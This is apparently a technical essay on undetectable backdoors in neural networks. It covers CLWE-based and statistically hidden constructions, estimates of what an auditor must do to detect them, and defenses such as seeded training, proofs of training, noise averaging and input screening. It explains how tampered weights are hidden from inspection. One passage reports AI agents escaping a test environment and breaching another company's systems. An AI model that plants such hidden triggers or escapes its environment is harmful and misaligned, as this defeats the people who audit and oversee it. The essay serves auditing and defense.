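*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests on small models of the CLWE type. The models had up to 128 inputs, and the secret direction involved up to 40 of them. None of six standard statistical tests distinguished the tampered models from honest ones. Collins and colleagues chose the sizes for convenience, did not check them against any known hardness threshold, and warn readers not to treat them as cryptographically meaningful.

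The number of possible supports gives a first estimate of the work an auditor would need at these sizes. There are about 2^37 ways to choose 10 coordinates out of 64, and about 2^111 ways to choose 40 out of 128.

Each count bounds the work of one particular attack, in which the auditor tries every support and solves the smaller CLWE problem on the chosen coordinates. The total work is the count multiplied by the work of solving one smaller problem. If all the nonzero coordinates had the same magnitude, the auditor would only have to try their signs, which gives 2^47 candidates in total in the first case and 2^151 in the second. An H100 could check 2^47 candidates in a couple of hours, but nobody could check 2^151. If the magnitudes differed, the auditor would instead have to run a lattice attack in 10 or 40 dimensions for each support.

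The counts do not show that the auditor must do this much work, and a better attack is easy to find. A standard trick against sparse LWE secrets, which Wenger and colleagues describe, is to discard some coordinates and hope that the secret is zero there. In CLWE, an unused coordinate contains only independent noise, so the auditor loses nothing by discarding it. If the auditor keeps a random half of the 64 coordinates, all 10 secret ones survive about once in 2,350 tries. The auditor therefore needs about 2,350 lattice attacks in 32 dimensions rather than 2^37 attacks in 10. LLL can handle 32 dimensions unless the noise is high.

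A random 96 of the 128 coordinates will include all 40 that matter only about once in 1.5 million (2^20.5) tries, so the auditor may do better to keep all 128. If the work grows by a quarter to a third of a bit per dimension, a 128-dimensional problem takes roughly 2^32 to 2^43 steps, which is at most hours of work for a single modern chip.

The proof does not guarantee security here either. For k = 40 and n = 128, the left-hand side of the condition in Gupte and colleagues is 67. With q = 3,329, the proof can then rely only on an LWE problem with at most five unknowns, which a laptop can solve instantly. For k = 10 and n = 64, the problem has at most two unknowns.

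These estimates are all carried over from LWE, and nobody seems to have published an attack on these models. The noise level and the number of neurons could change the figures considerably. Still, there is good reason to think that the computation an audit requires is tens of bits below the larger support count, 2^111. Someone who took that count for the auditor's workload would see a comfortable security margin.

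### Why passing standard tests is weak evidence

Collins and colleagues compared the distribution of the weights with a bell curve in two ways, looked for unusual directions in the spread of the data, and compared the models' outputs in three ways. A tampered model would pass such tests even if the underlying problem were trivial.

The test for unusual spread looks for the same signal as the variance attack on CLWE, a signal of the order of exp(−γ²). With a secret in 10 dimensions and γ at the theorem's minimum, an auditor would need roughly 2^58 samples to see it. A network with a few thousand hidden neurons supplies only a few thousand samples, so the test had no chance of succeeding, even though lattice reduction in 10 dimensions takes a fraction of a second. Tests of individual weights fail for a similar reason, because each weight mixes the secret direction with many others.

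The study also ran its tests on pairs of honest models and again found no significant differences, which shows that the tests rarely give false positives. Checking whether they can detect anything would require running them on data with a known pattern of the same kind, or applying them along the secret direction.

Theorists have met a more serious form of the same difficulty. Since they can't prove that such problems are hard, they often prove instead that large families of algorithms fail to solve them. Two important families are low-degree polynomials, which include many spectral methods, and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful general technique for optimisation. For a surprising number of statistical problems, the best known method belongs to one of the families they study this way, so the failure of all these families looked like strong evidence that a problem was hard.

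Zadik and colleagues found a counterexample. The task is to recover a hidden direction from data whose positions along it are exactly +1 or −1. Low-degree polynomials need about n² samples, and sum-of-squares methods fail with fewer than about n^1.5. The LLL algorithm succeeds with n + 1. An older example is learning a parity function, which tests whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Both families of methods fail there, but Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, succeeds.

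Both exceptions need data with almost no noise, and Zadik and colleagues still regard lower bounds against families of algorithms as meaningful. Lattice problems give additional support for the hardness of CLWE with enough noise, and Bruna and colleagues also prove a lower bound for it against algorithms that see only averages over the data. Six off-the-shelf tests are a far weaker challenge than any of these families. A hider would need a record of serious lattice attacks that failed at the model's own dimension and noise level.

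### Does a larger model help the hider?

Models with 64 or 128 inputs are small, and real models have billions of weights. At a large enough dimension, known attacks do become infeasible. A classifier for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If the secret direction involved all of them, the LWE rates would suggest 196 to 249 bits of security, and breaking that would take more computation than any auditor could perform. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, and a secret direction involving all of those would be even further out of reach.

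The size of the auditor's problem depends on the number of inputs to the model, not the number of weights, and the bank's loan form sets the number of inputs. A network with 200 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has about 200,000 weights leading into its hidden layer. With a billion hidden neurons it would have 200 billion, but the auditor's problem would still have 200 dimensions.

We also can't infer the dimension of the hard problem from the size of a large language model, because the two white-box theorems don't apply to such models. The theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights stay random, while GPT-3 has 96 layers, all of them trained. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and the lists of numbers passed between its layers have 12,288 entries, which would be ample for CLWE if the theorems applied.

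Even where the theorems do apply, the hidden structure has to grow along with the inputs. Suppose the number of inputs rises from 64 to 12,288 while the secret still involves only 10 of them. The number of possible supports rises from 2^37 to 2^114, or about 10 bits for each doubling of the inputs. But an attacker can split the secret into two halves of five coordinates, store every possibility for one half in a table, and look for a match with the other. There are only about 2^61 ways to choose five coordinates. Wenger and colleagues used this type of attack and found that memory was its main limit. A table for secrets with ten nonzero coordinates among 1,024 would have taken hundreds of terabytes. With 40 secret coordinates instead of 10, each doubling adds about 40 bits, and there are far too many possible halves to store.

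A hider may have reasons to keep the secret sparse, so an auditor should not assume that the secret uses every available input. An audit claim based on CLWE should therefore state the number of inputs, the number the secret uses, and the noise level, since low noise can make lattice reduction feasible even in a fairly large dimension.

In the sparse PCA result, a wider model can help the auditor, because each additional neuron is one more sample. For a pattern of fixed strength, known efficient methods succeed once there are more than roughly k² samples, where k is the number of coordinates that the secret direction involves. The hider therefore needs k to be above about 32 with 1,000 hidden neurons, and above about 1,000 with a million. The bank's form has only 200 fields, so k can't exceed 200. By this rule, if the hidden layer had more than about 40,000 neurons, the known methods would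 succeed for any k the hider could choose, unless the hider made the pattern fainter.

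## Statistical hiding, where extra computation does not help the auditor

In both white-box results of 2022, the weights of a tampered model contain a pattern that an auditor with unlimited computation could find. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a proof that, for a certain class of networks, tampering changes the probability distribution of the weights so little that even an auditor with unlimited computation would struggle to detect it. Cryptographers call this statistical hiding. Extra computation barely helps the auditor, but some chance of detection remains, and the hider can reduce it only by changing the shape of the network.

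### Total variation distance

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time, and an observer who sees one toss must say which. The best rule is to answer "biased" on heads, which gives that answer 51% of the time for the biased coin and 50% for the fair one, an advantage of 0.01. More computing power could not improve on this, because a single toss contains no further evidence.

The general measure is the total variation distance. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under two distributions, the distance between them is

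d = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. For the two coins it is ½ · (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

For models, x ranges over all possible lists of weights. Any auditing method divides these lists into those it flags and those it passes. The advantage is greatest, and equals d, when the auditor flags exactly the lists that tampering makes more likely. An auditor who also uses random numbers averages over several such divisions, so the advantage can't exceed that of the best one.

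So no auditor has an advantage above d. In the notation of concrete security, the test is (t, d)-secure for every t. Faster chips, quantum computers and better algorithms do not change this limit, and neither does keeping the model for thirty years.

### Which networks the theorem covers

Let n be the number of inputs and m the number of values that the first layer passes on. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance between tampered and honest models is at most about √(m/n), up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. The networks must meet three conditions:

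- The first layer is a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers that compresses the input, so m is much smaller than n, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in what they receive can't cause a very large change in the output, nor a large change a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

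Some engineers use fixed random layers like this because they shrink the data while roughly preserving the distances between points. The second condition is more restrictive. It excludes ReLU, a very common component that turns every negative number into zero, though it allows a variant called leaky ReLU. It also excludes any later layer that compresses its input, so the bank's classifier would normally fail, since it has to reduce each input to one decision.

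The limit on detection depends only on the first condition, because the later layers come from the same training procedure in both cases, and processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. The other two conditions support a second guarantee, about what the hider gains.

The hider gains a secret that, for any input, yields a very different input to which the model gives nearly the same output. Untampered models of the same shape almost always have such pairs too, but nobody knows where they are. Under this theorem, a tampered model therefore differs from an untampered one mainly in what the hider knows, which is why an auditor can learn so little from the weights.

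### The bound at real sizes

To show that such networks are usable, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. A simple classifier that used its output was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. But √(256/784) is about 0.57, and an auditor with that advantage would be right more than 78% of the time if a fair coin decided which model to hand over, so the bound gives almost no assurance at these sizes. The paper leaves the exact distance at particular sizes to future work.

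The next table shows how much the first layer must compress to reach a given distance. The third column includes the logarithmic factor, and both columns assume that the unstated constant is 1.

| Distance | n/m from √(m/n) alone | n/m with the logarithm | Inputs if m = 256, without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | about 650 | 26,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 117,000 | 2.6 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | about 17 million | 256 million |
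| 2^−40 | 2^80 | about 2^86 | 2^88 |

Large colour photographs could conceivably achieve a distance of 1%, but not 2^−40, an error size that cryptographers routinely require. For the bank's 200 fields, the distance would be 32% if the first layer reduced them to 20 numbers. It would be 7% if the layer reduced them to a single number, but the result would be a poor loan model.

The distance shrinks to zero as n grows, provided that m grows more slowly. But it is never negligible in the technical sense, because m is at least 1, so √(m/n) is at least 1/√n. The statistical bound holds even against an auditor with unlimited computation, but at realistic sizes it allows an advantage of a few percent or more. A computational guarantee can hold the auditor to a far smaller advantage, but only if the auditor's computation is limited.

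A better proof could not remove this weakness, because the paper also gives a fast test that comes close to the limit. The auditor sums the squares of the first-layer weights. In an honest model this sum averages mn, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). In a tampered model the average is about m lower. For the clothing network, the honest average is 200,704 with a standard deviation of 634, and tampering lowers the average by about 256, or 0.4 standard deviations. With the best cut-off, the test gives the auditor an advantage of about 0.16 and takes only about 200,000 multiplications. The true distance for that network is therefore at least 0.16.

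When n/m is large, the test's advantage is roughly 0.28·√(m/n). At n/m = 10,000, the advantage is about 0.3%, while the upper bound, including its logarithm, is about 3% if its constant is 1. In that case, even unlimited computation could improve on this simple sum by a factor of about ten at most.

### Auditing several models from one source

More evidence helps the auditor even though more computation does not. An observer who could toss the coin 10,000 times would usually recognise it. An auditor can likewise gain evidence by examining many models from the same producer, as long as the producer generated each first layer independently, because copies of one model provide no more evidence than a single copy.

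The distance for k models is at most k·d, since replacing the honest models with tampered ones one at a time adds at most d at each step. This bound overstates what the auditor gains from seeing more models. For 100 tosses of the coin, the bound is 1, while the true distance is about 0.08.

A better bound uses the Rényi divergence, which is

D = ln E[(p(x)/q(x))²],

where p is the tampered distribution, q is the honest one, and the average E is over honest models. For k independent models, the ratio of probabilities is the product of the k separate ratios. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The divergence for k models is therefore exactly kD. A standard inequality then gives

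distance for k models ≤ √(kD/2).

For the coins, D is 0.0004, so the bound for 100 tosses is 0.14. For the networks in the theorem, D is at most about m/n, again up to a constant and a logarithm. The auditor's total advantage is therefore at most about √(k·m/n), which stays small until k approaches n/m.

Summing the squared weights of all k models achieves the same rate of growth, because the drop in the total is k times larger than for one model, while the standard deviation is only √k times larger. The table shows the resulting advantage.

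| Models audited | Clothing network, n/m ≈ 3 | n/m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 96% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 28% |
| 200,000 | nearly 100% | 89% |

The auditor needs about 22·n/m models to be right 95% of the time, which is 66 for the clothing network and about 216,000 at n/m = 10,000. If a million Snoogle clients pooled their models, the test would work for any n/m below about 46,000.

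These figures assume that the producer tampers with every model or with none. If it tampers with one in ten, the drop in the total is a tenth as large, and this test needs a hundred times as many models. The auditor must also know the honest distribution very precisely. With 784 inputs, tampering lowers the average squared weight by only 0.13%, so an honest firm whose weights were all 0.06% too small would appear to have tampered, and pooling more models would strengthen the false evidence against it.

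### The guarantee that still depends on computation

The second guarantee is that nobody without the secret can find even one special pair. This guarantee can't be statistical, because an unlimited auditor could try every pair of inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues prove it assuming LWE is hard, using a reduction that squares the auditor's success probability.

They measure the hider's power by comparing output distances. The backdoor's strength is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest distance between the outputs of any of the hider's pairs. Ignoring constants and the effect of later layers, the theorem guarantees a strength of about

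2^(n/m) / √(nm).

A value above 1 means the hider can do something that outsiders can't. For the clothing network, the formula gives 8.4/448, or about 0.02, so at that size the theorem guarantees neither useful concealment nor useful power. With m = 256, the strength passes 1 when n/m is about 10. Each layer of leaky ReLU at the usual setting can lower the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100, so a network with four such layers would need an n/m of about 37 to pass 1.

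At n/m = 10,000, the formula gives a number with about 3,000 digits, which no real network could achieve. The proof allows as many bits of precision as needed, but an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant bits. Rounding would limit how close the hider's pairs could get to roughly one part in 2^24 of a typical distance.

The experiments on this guarantee used single-layer networks and four algorithms. Three ran with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30. One of these picks the input that affects the output least, and the other two come from earlier work on the same problem and had 100 attempts each. The best pairs these three found had output distances of 0.03 to 0.13. The hider's pairs had distances of 1.6 to 3.3 ten-billionths, about 200 to 400 million times smaller. The fourth algorithm was LLL, which the researchers tried only up to n = 50 because they expected rounding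 errors to make it fail at larger sizes. All the searches covered only pairs whose inputs differ by at most 1 in each position, although the guarantee allows the full range of values.

These networks also fall outside the statistical theorem. The hider's pairs were so close that an honest network of that size would almost certainly contain no pair like them, so an auditor with unlimited computation who found one would have proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical hiding fails in such cases. They think it plausible that no efficient test could tell the models apart, but leave the question open. The paper therefore has no experiment on a network for which both guarantees are known to hold.

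### How the tests compare with lattice records

Lattice attacks have succeeded in far more than 50 or even 100 dimensions. XJTLU (2026), the press office of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University in China, announced in January that a team there had solved a public shortest-vector challenge in 210 dimensions. In March, according to XJTLU, the same team solved Kyber-256-k1, a scaled-down version of the ML-KEM encryption standard. The team used 16 consumer graphics cards, and the total work was equivalent to 15 months on one card.

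By the usual estimate for random lattices, the hider's secret in each of the three tests with n = 100 corresponds to the shortest vector of a 100-dimensional lattice. *Sieving with Streamed Memory Access* (Zhao, Ding and Yang, 2025) reports running times of about six minutes for 140 dimensions and eight hours for 160. At that rate, 100 dimensions should take well under a minute. The attack would need more precise arithmetic to control rounding errors, but record-setting lattice computations already handle such errors at twice the dimension. Nobody appears to have published this attack on the tampered networks, and it might meet difficulties that the estimate misses. Until someone tries it, the experiments are poor evidence that a well-equipped auditor would fail at these sizes.

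The records also allow a rough estimate of the dimension a hider would need. Zhao and colleagues solved a 183-dimensional challenge in 30 days on 112 processor cores, using about 2^67 operations. The number of operations in sieving grows by a factor of 2^0.292 per dimension, so an attack would take 2^128 operations at roughly 390 dimensions. This is close to 400, the dimension at which current standards would become vulnerable according to the team's leader, Jintai Ding (XJTLU, 2025).

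Adding inputs never makes it harder for an auditor to find a pair of a given closeness, because the auditor can leave any inputs unchanged. The difficulty has to come from m, the number of first-layer values that must all nearly agree. A hider who wants both guarantees therefore needs an m large enough to defeat lattice attacks and an n thousands of times larger than m. The paper doesn't specify how large m should be.

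Any such choice would need a generous allowance for better attacks. In 2010 researchers estimated that solving one LWE problem with 256 dimensions would take about 2^150 operations. Zhao and colleagues now put it at about 2^118, a loss of 32 bits in 15 years. They attribute most of the practical progress of the past decade to improvements that leave the exponent of 0.292 unchanged, so an asymptotic comparison would not have shown it. The exponent rested on unproved assumptions until *Smooth Sailing through Spherical Shells* (Doulgerakis and Laarhoven, 2026) proved it for random lattices. The proof confirms that the attack is as fast as people believed, but doesn't rule out a faster one.

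Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices does not affect this guarantee, because the backdoor theorem assumes plain LWE.

If lattice attacks became good enough, the bank could find special pairs in its own model and learn which inputs the model confuses. But where the statistical guarantee holds, finding them would be almost no evidence against Snoogle, because the bank could expect to find such pairs in an honest model too.

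## What an auditor can do without solving the hard problem

An auditor who has only the weights of a statistically hidden network learns almost nothing from them, even with unlimited computation. A bank that had chosen the random numbers for the first layer itself could settle the question in milliseconds, by generating the layer again and comparing the two. The step from a theorem to a claim about audits therefore needs a closer look. Written out, the argument is:

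1. No efficient auditor can tell a tampered model from an honest one by examining the model.
2. Examining the model is all the auditor can do, and the audit consists of telling the two apart.
3. The audit is therefore infeasible.

The proofs establish line 1. Line 2 is an assumption about the auditor's position, and it is often false.

Suppose one of Snoogle's customers gives the bank the original and doctored versions of a loan application. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their CLWE-based backdoor as "highly replicable", because anyone who has seen one doctored input can make others. The difference between the two versions is the secret, so the bank can check the weights against it. In an honest model, a neuron's weights would fall within a tenth of a layer's spacing from the centre of a layer about one time in five. The chance of twenty neurons all doing so is about 1 in 100 trillion.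 The check takes 4,000 multiplications, while an auditor without the two applications might need 2^50 steps or more.

### Choosing the random numbers

In both white-box results of 2022, the hider runs the training procedure that the client ordered, on the client's own data, and can tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this. The client can supply the numbers, the hider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. If servers generate them, each commits to a random string before seeing the others' strings, and the result combines all the strings, so one honest server is enough to prevent tampering.

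This takes almost no work. A network with 200 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 200,000 random weights in its first layer, and a public generator can produce them all from a 256-bit seed. Training never changes these weights, so the bank can compare them with its own copy. The same check works on the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose first layer is also random and fixed. The bank should reveal the seed only after both sides have settled the data and the procedure, so that Snoogle can't tailor either to the seed.

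The comparison covers only the random layer, so the bank would also have to retrain the output layer or get other evidence about it. Choosing the random numbers doesn't help against the signature-based construction, which doesn't depend on them. If training changes every layer, as it does in most modern networks, the bank can't tell from the finished weights which random numbers the developer started from, so it needs evidence about the whole training run.

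### Proving that the training was honest

A developer can supply that evidence as a cryptographic proof that running a declared procedure on declared data with a declared seed produced exactly these weights. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, describes a version in which an honest party supplies the randomness and the proof reveals nothing else about the training. This prevents the hider from departing from the procedure, so it also covers the signature-based construction.

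*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work. The developer rewrites the computation as a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values with a short fingerprint, which prevents it from changing them later. The verifier then issues random challenges. For example, checking a claim about a sum of 2^30 terms takes only 30 rounds, and a developer who cheats will almost certainly fail one of them.

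The developer does nearly all of this work, while the auditor's check takes seconds at most. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would then take up to 69 hours, which would be feasible for a developer. At the same ratio, Colossus 2 would need about 11 years to prove the 10^27-operation training run that it could perform in four days. The proof would probably take even longer, because this fine-tuning method changes only a small add-on to the model, while full training changes every weight.

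The bank can tolerate the overhead. If its classifier trains in one minute, a proof that takes 1,000 times as long would be ready in about 17 hours. Many of the one-hidden-layer networks in the white-box theorems are small enough to train with such a proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of full training as "prohibitively expensive" for large language models and certifies a model's test results instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test inputs, and the developer proves the score. For the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof takes 131 seconds and the auditor's check takes less than half a second. The method stops a developer from switching models or preparing for the test questions, but like the bank's own accuracy check, it wouldn't reveal a rare trigger.

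Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious problem than cost. Verified training suits a client who knows which procedure to run and lacks only the computers. If Snoogle also supplies the expertise, it chooses the procedure, and a proof that it followed that procedure may be worth little. Alam and Saalmann add that cryptography can't force anyone to use honest training data. This gap is less serious when the hider controls only the labels, because Kaneko's theorem then applies and the auditor can rerun the training.

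### Adding noise to the inputs

The bank can also act alone by making many copies of an application, adding random noise to each, and averaging the model's answers. The averaging smooths out abrupt changes in the model's output near any one input.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two bounds for models whose output lies between −1 and 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most 3.84·r/σ, however maliciously the model was built. The averaging also adds an error of at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates in each input and L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input. The second bound assumes that the data are evenly spread.

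For the bank's 200 fields, limiting the change in output to 0.5 requires σ to be 7.7 times r. To keep the added error below 0.1, the correct answer must then change by less than 0.0005 over the distance r. A change in the last digits of a loan amount might meet this condition, but a large change in income is very unlikely to.

The paper also gives an asymptotic example, a sufficiently smooth task with d yes-or-no inputs. A hider would have to flip on the order of √d inputs to change the output much. If the model's average error is 0.1, the constants in the example guarantee protection against a single flip only when d exceeds about 560 million.

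The number of runs is constant in the asymptotic sense too. The paper's formula requires about 106,000 runs per application to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence. One modern chip could do this in a fraction of a second for a small classifier, but a language model would take 106,000 times as long to answer as it does with a single run.

Alam and Saalmann explain that an earlier form of the method (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a separate guarantee for each input. If 99% of the input's noisy copies get the same answer, no change to the input smaller than 2.3σ can alter the majority answer. If only 60% agree, the guarantee covers only changes smaller than 0.25σ.

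All of this depends on knowing how large the hider's changes are. A hider who knows the noise level can plan to make larger changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the noise needed to stop those changes might make the classifier useless even on ordinary inputs. They also considered having the client train the model for a few more rounds, but proved that the signature-based backdoor can survive this.

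### Correcting answers without finding the fault

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a client can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Alam and Saalmann illustrate this with a calculator that gives wrong answers to a few unknown sums. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number r, asks for (x + r) + (y − r), and repeats with new values of r. The most common answer is almost always right, because the randomly chosen sums are rarely among the faulty ones.

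The method extends to any task whose correct answers are given by a polynomial. Suppose the polynomial is a quadratic in exact modular arithmetic and the model is wrong on at most one input in nine. The client draws a random line through the input it cares about and queries the model at three other points on the line. Each point is individually a uniformly random input, so all three answers are right with probability at least two thirds. Three correct answers determine the quadratic along the line, and therefore the correct answer at the original input. Repeating this 101 times and taking the majority answer uses 303 queries and brings the chance of error below one in a thousand. Relearning a quadratic in 200 variables would require estimating about 20,000 coefficients.

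The 2024 paper proves similar results for ordinary real numbers when the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The client only queries the model, so it doesn't matter how well the hider has concealed anything in the weights or which hard problem protects it. The guarantee depends on the true labels, which the hider doesn't choose. But nobody knows whether loan decisions have the required structure, and Vafa's lecture left open whether natural language does in any meaningful sense.

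### Checking the inputs instead of the weights

An auditor can also look for doctored applications as they arrive. The CLWE theorem, which concerns networks built from random Fourier features (RFF), gives the distance a doctored input may lie from the original. This distance is 2√k if k fields change, typically 2 units per field, which is large for such a network. Under the 2022 paper's definition of similarity, two inputs only half a unit apart have a similarity below 1%, so the network can learn well only if honest data lie closer together than that. An application with ten altered fields would lie about 6.3 units from the original, probably outside the range of normal applications.

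*Rethinking the Stealthiness of Cryptographically Undetectable Backdoors in Practical RFF Learning*, accepted by the data-mining conference KDD 2026, examines how stealthy such backdoors are in practice. Its code, CryptoAILab's *CryptoBackdoor*, uses the datasets CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Covertype (land records).

The bank could start by flagging any application with an entry beyond a set threshold. This takes one comparison per field and doesn't require solving a lattice problem.

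Such a test is more useful the fewer honest inputs it flags. Suppose that 0.1% of honest applications exceed the threshold, and that 20 of every 100,000 applications are doctored ones from Snoogle's customers. If the test caught all 20, it would flag about 120 applications, one in six of them doctored, and the bank's staff could examine them all by hand. If it flagged 5% of honest applications instead, they would have to examine about 5,000.

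A threshold detects only changes that are large compared with ordinary variation, and no similar test can work against every hider. Christiano and colleagues' obfuscation theorem covers exactly this task, judging a single input, and the filtering theorems set comparable limits for prompts.

### What limits ordinary audits

Most audits look for something more ordinary than a cryptographic backdoor. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can trade one resource for another. For each of three tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditing. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could access, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, and ran every combination 64 times.

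The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. The second was to detect when a developer reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The third was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The score for the last two tasks is the chance that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer above a random honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

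| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group differences (average error) | 0.01 to 0.03 lower | 0.04 to 0.10 lower, except with small probes | 0.02 to 0.10 lower |
| Substituted answers (score) | 0.19 higher in all | Little gain beyond about 100 | Rarely any gain |
| Lies (score) | 0.13 higher with one hidden layer, then at most 0.01 per layer | 0.17 higher without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 higher |

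More compute made up for less access only in the first task, where the model's outputs already contain what the auditor needs. In the second, a probe given only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. In the third, 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers gave an average score of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer. For one of the four models, however, more transcripts could make up for the lack of access to hidden layers.

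Access didn't guarantee success either. When Goyal and colleagues tested the lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training data, the average score with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Additional transcripts usually lowered the score slightly.

This study measures compute by the size of its probes, which have at most 200,000 parameters. That is tiny compared with the budgets of 2^80 steps considered earlier, so the study can't show what a very large search would achieve. None of its tasks involved a hidden trigger, either. Its results do suggest that a bigger probe won't recover evidence that is missing from what the auditor sees.

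Some limits don't depend on computation at all. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies calibration, which means that a model claiming 90% confidence is right 90% of the time. The smallest average calibration error that an auditor can reliably measure is about

(Lε/m)^(1/3),

where m is the number of test questions with known answers, ε is the model's error rate, and L is how quickly the calibration gap can change as the model's confidence changes. With L = 1 and an error rate of 15%, the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a standard knowledge test, give a limit of 0.022. A single subject with 250 questions gives 0.084, which is larger than the improvements of 0.02 to 0.05 that developers typically claim. Halving the limit takes eight times as many questions.

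To detect a calibration error as large as a model's error rate ε, an auditor needs at least about 1/ε labelled questions, so better models are harder to check in this sense. For a model that errs once in 10,000 answers, that means at least about 10,000 questions. Wang proves that access to the weights doesn't remove this limit unless the weights narrow the possible errors to a family with few parameters. Having another AI system grade the answers doesn't help either if that system doesn't have the correct answers. Choosing questions according to the model's confidence does help. With m labelled questions, the limit on how precisely the auditor can measure calibration error then becomes about √(ε/m), which is 0.003 for MMLU if constants are ignored.

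These limits concern calibration. The number of tests needed to find a hidden trigger depends on how rare the trigger is. If a fraction f of inputs causes misbehavior, an auditor needs to test about 3/f random inputs for a 95% chance of hitting one. That is three million inputs when f is one in a million, and about 2^130 when f is 2^−128. Random testing is therefore infeasible for the rarest triggers, and showing this doesn't require a cryptographic theorem.

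### When the developer refuses

Defenders of the infeasibility claim can reply that line 2 of the argument often describes real audits. Companies resist giving auditors access because it may expose trade secrets or private data, and auditors usually can't compel them. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened in 2026 after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only outside investigation. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public from their report.

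An auditor in that position is worse off than the one in the white-box theorems, who at least has the complete model. The strongest alternatives need the developer's cooperation. Snoogle must accept the bank's seed before training and produce a proof of training afterwards. If Snoogle has already delivered the model and destroyed its records, the bank can't recreate either step. The same is true of a model that the bank downloads from an anonymous source.

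The bank can still add noise, correct answers and screen inputs without the developer's help. Each method depends on a condition that the bank may be unable to confirm, such as a limit on the size of the hider's changes or a simple structure in the true labels. When those conditions fail and the developer refuses every other measure, the theorem applies to the audit.

But a customer or a legislature can influence whether a developer refuses to cooperate, whereas nobody can change how hard LWE is. A bank that is still negotiating with Snoogle can insist on a contract that requires Snoogle to train the model with a random seed the bank chooses. For a small classifier, the bank can also demand a proof of training.
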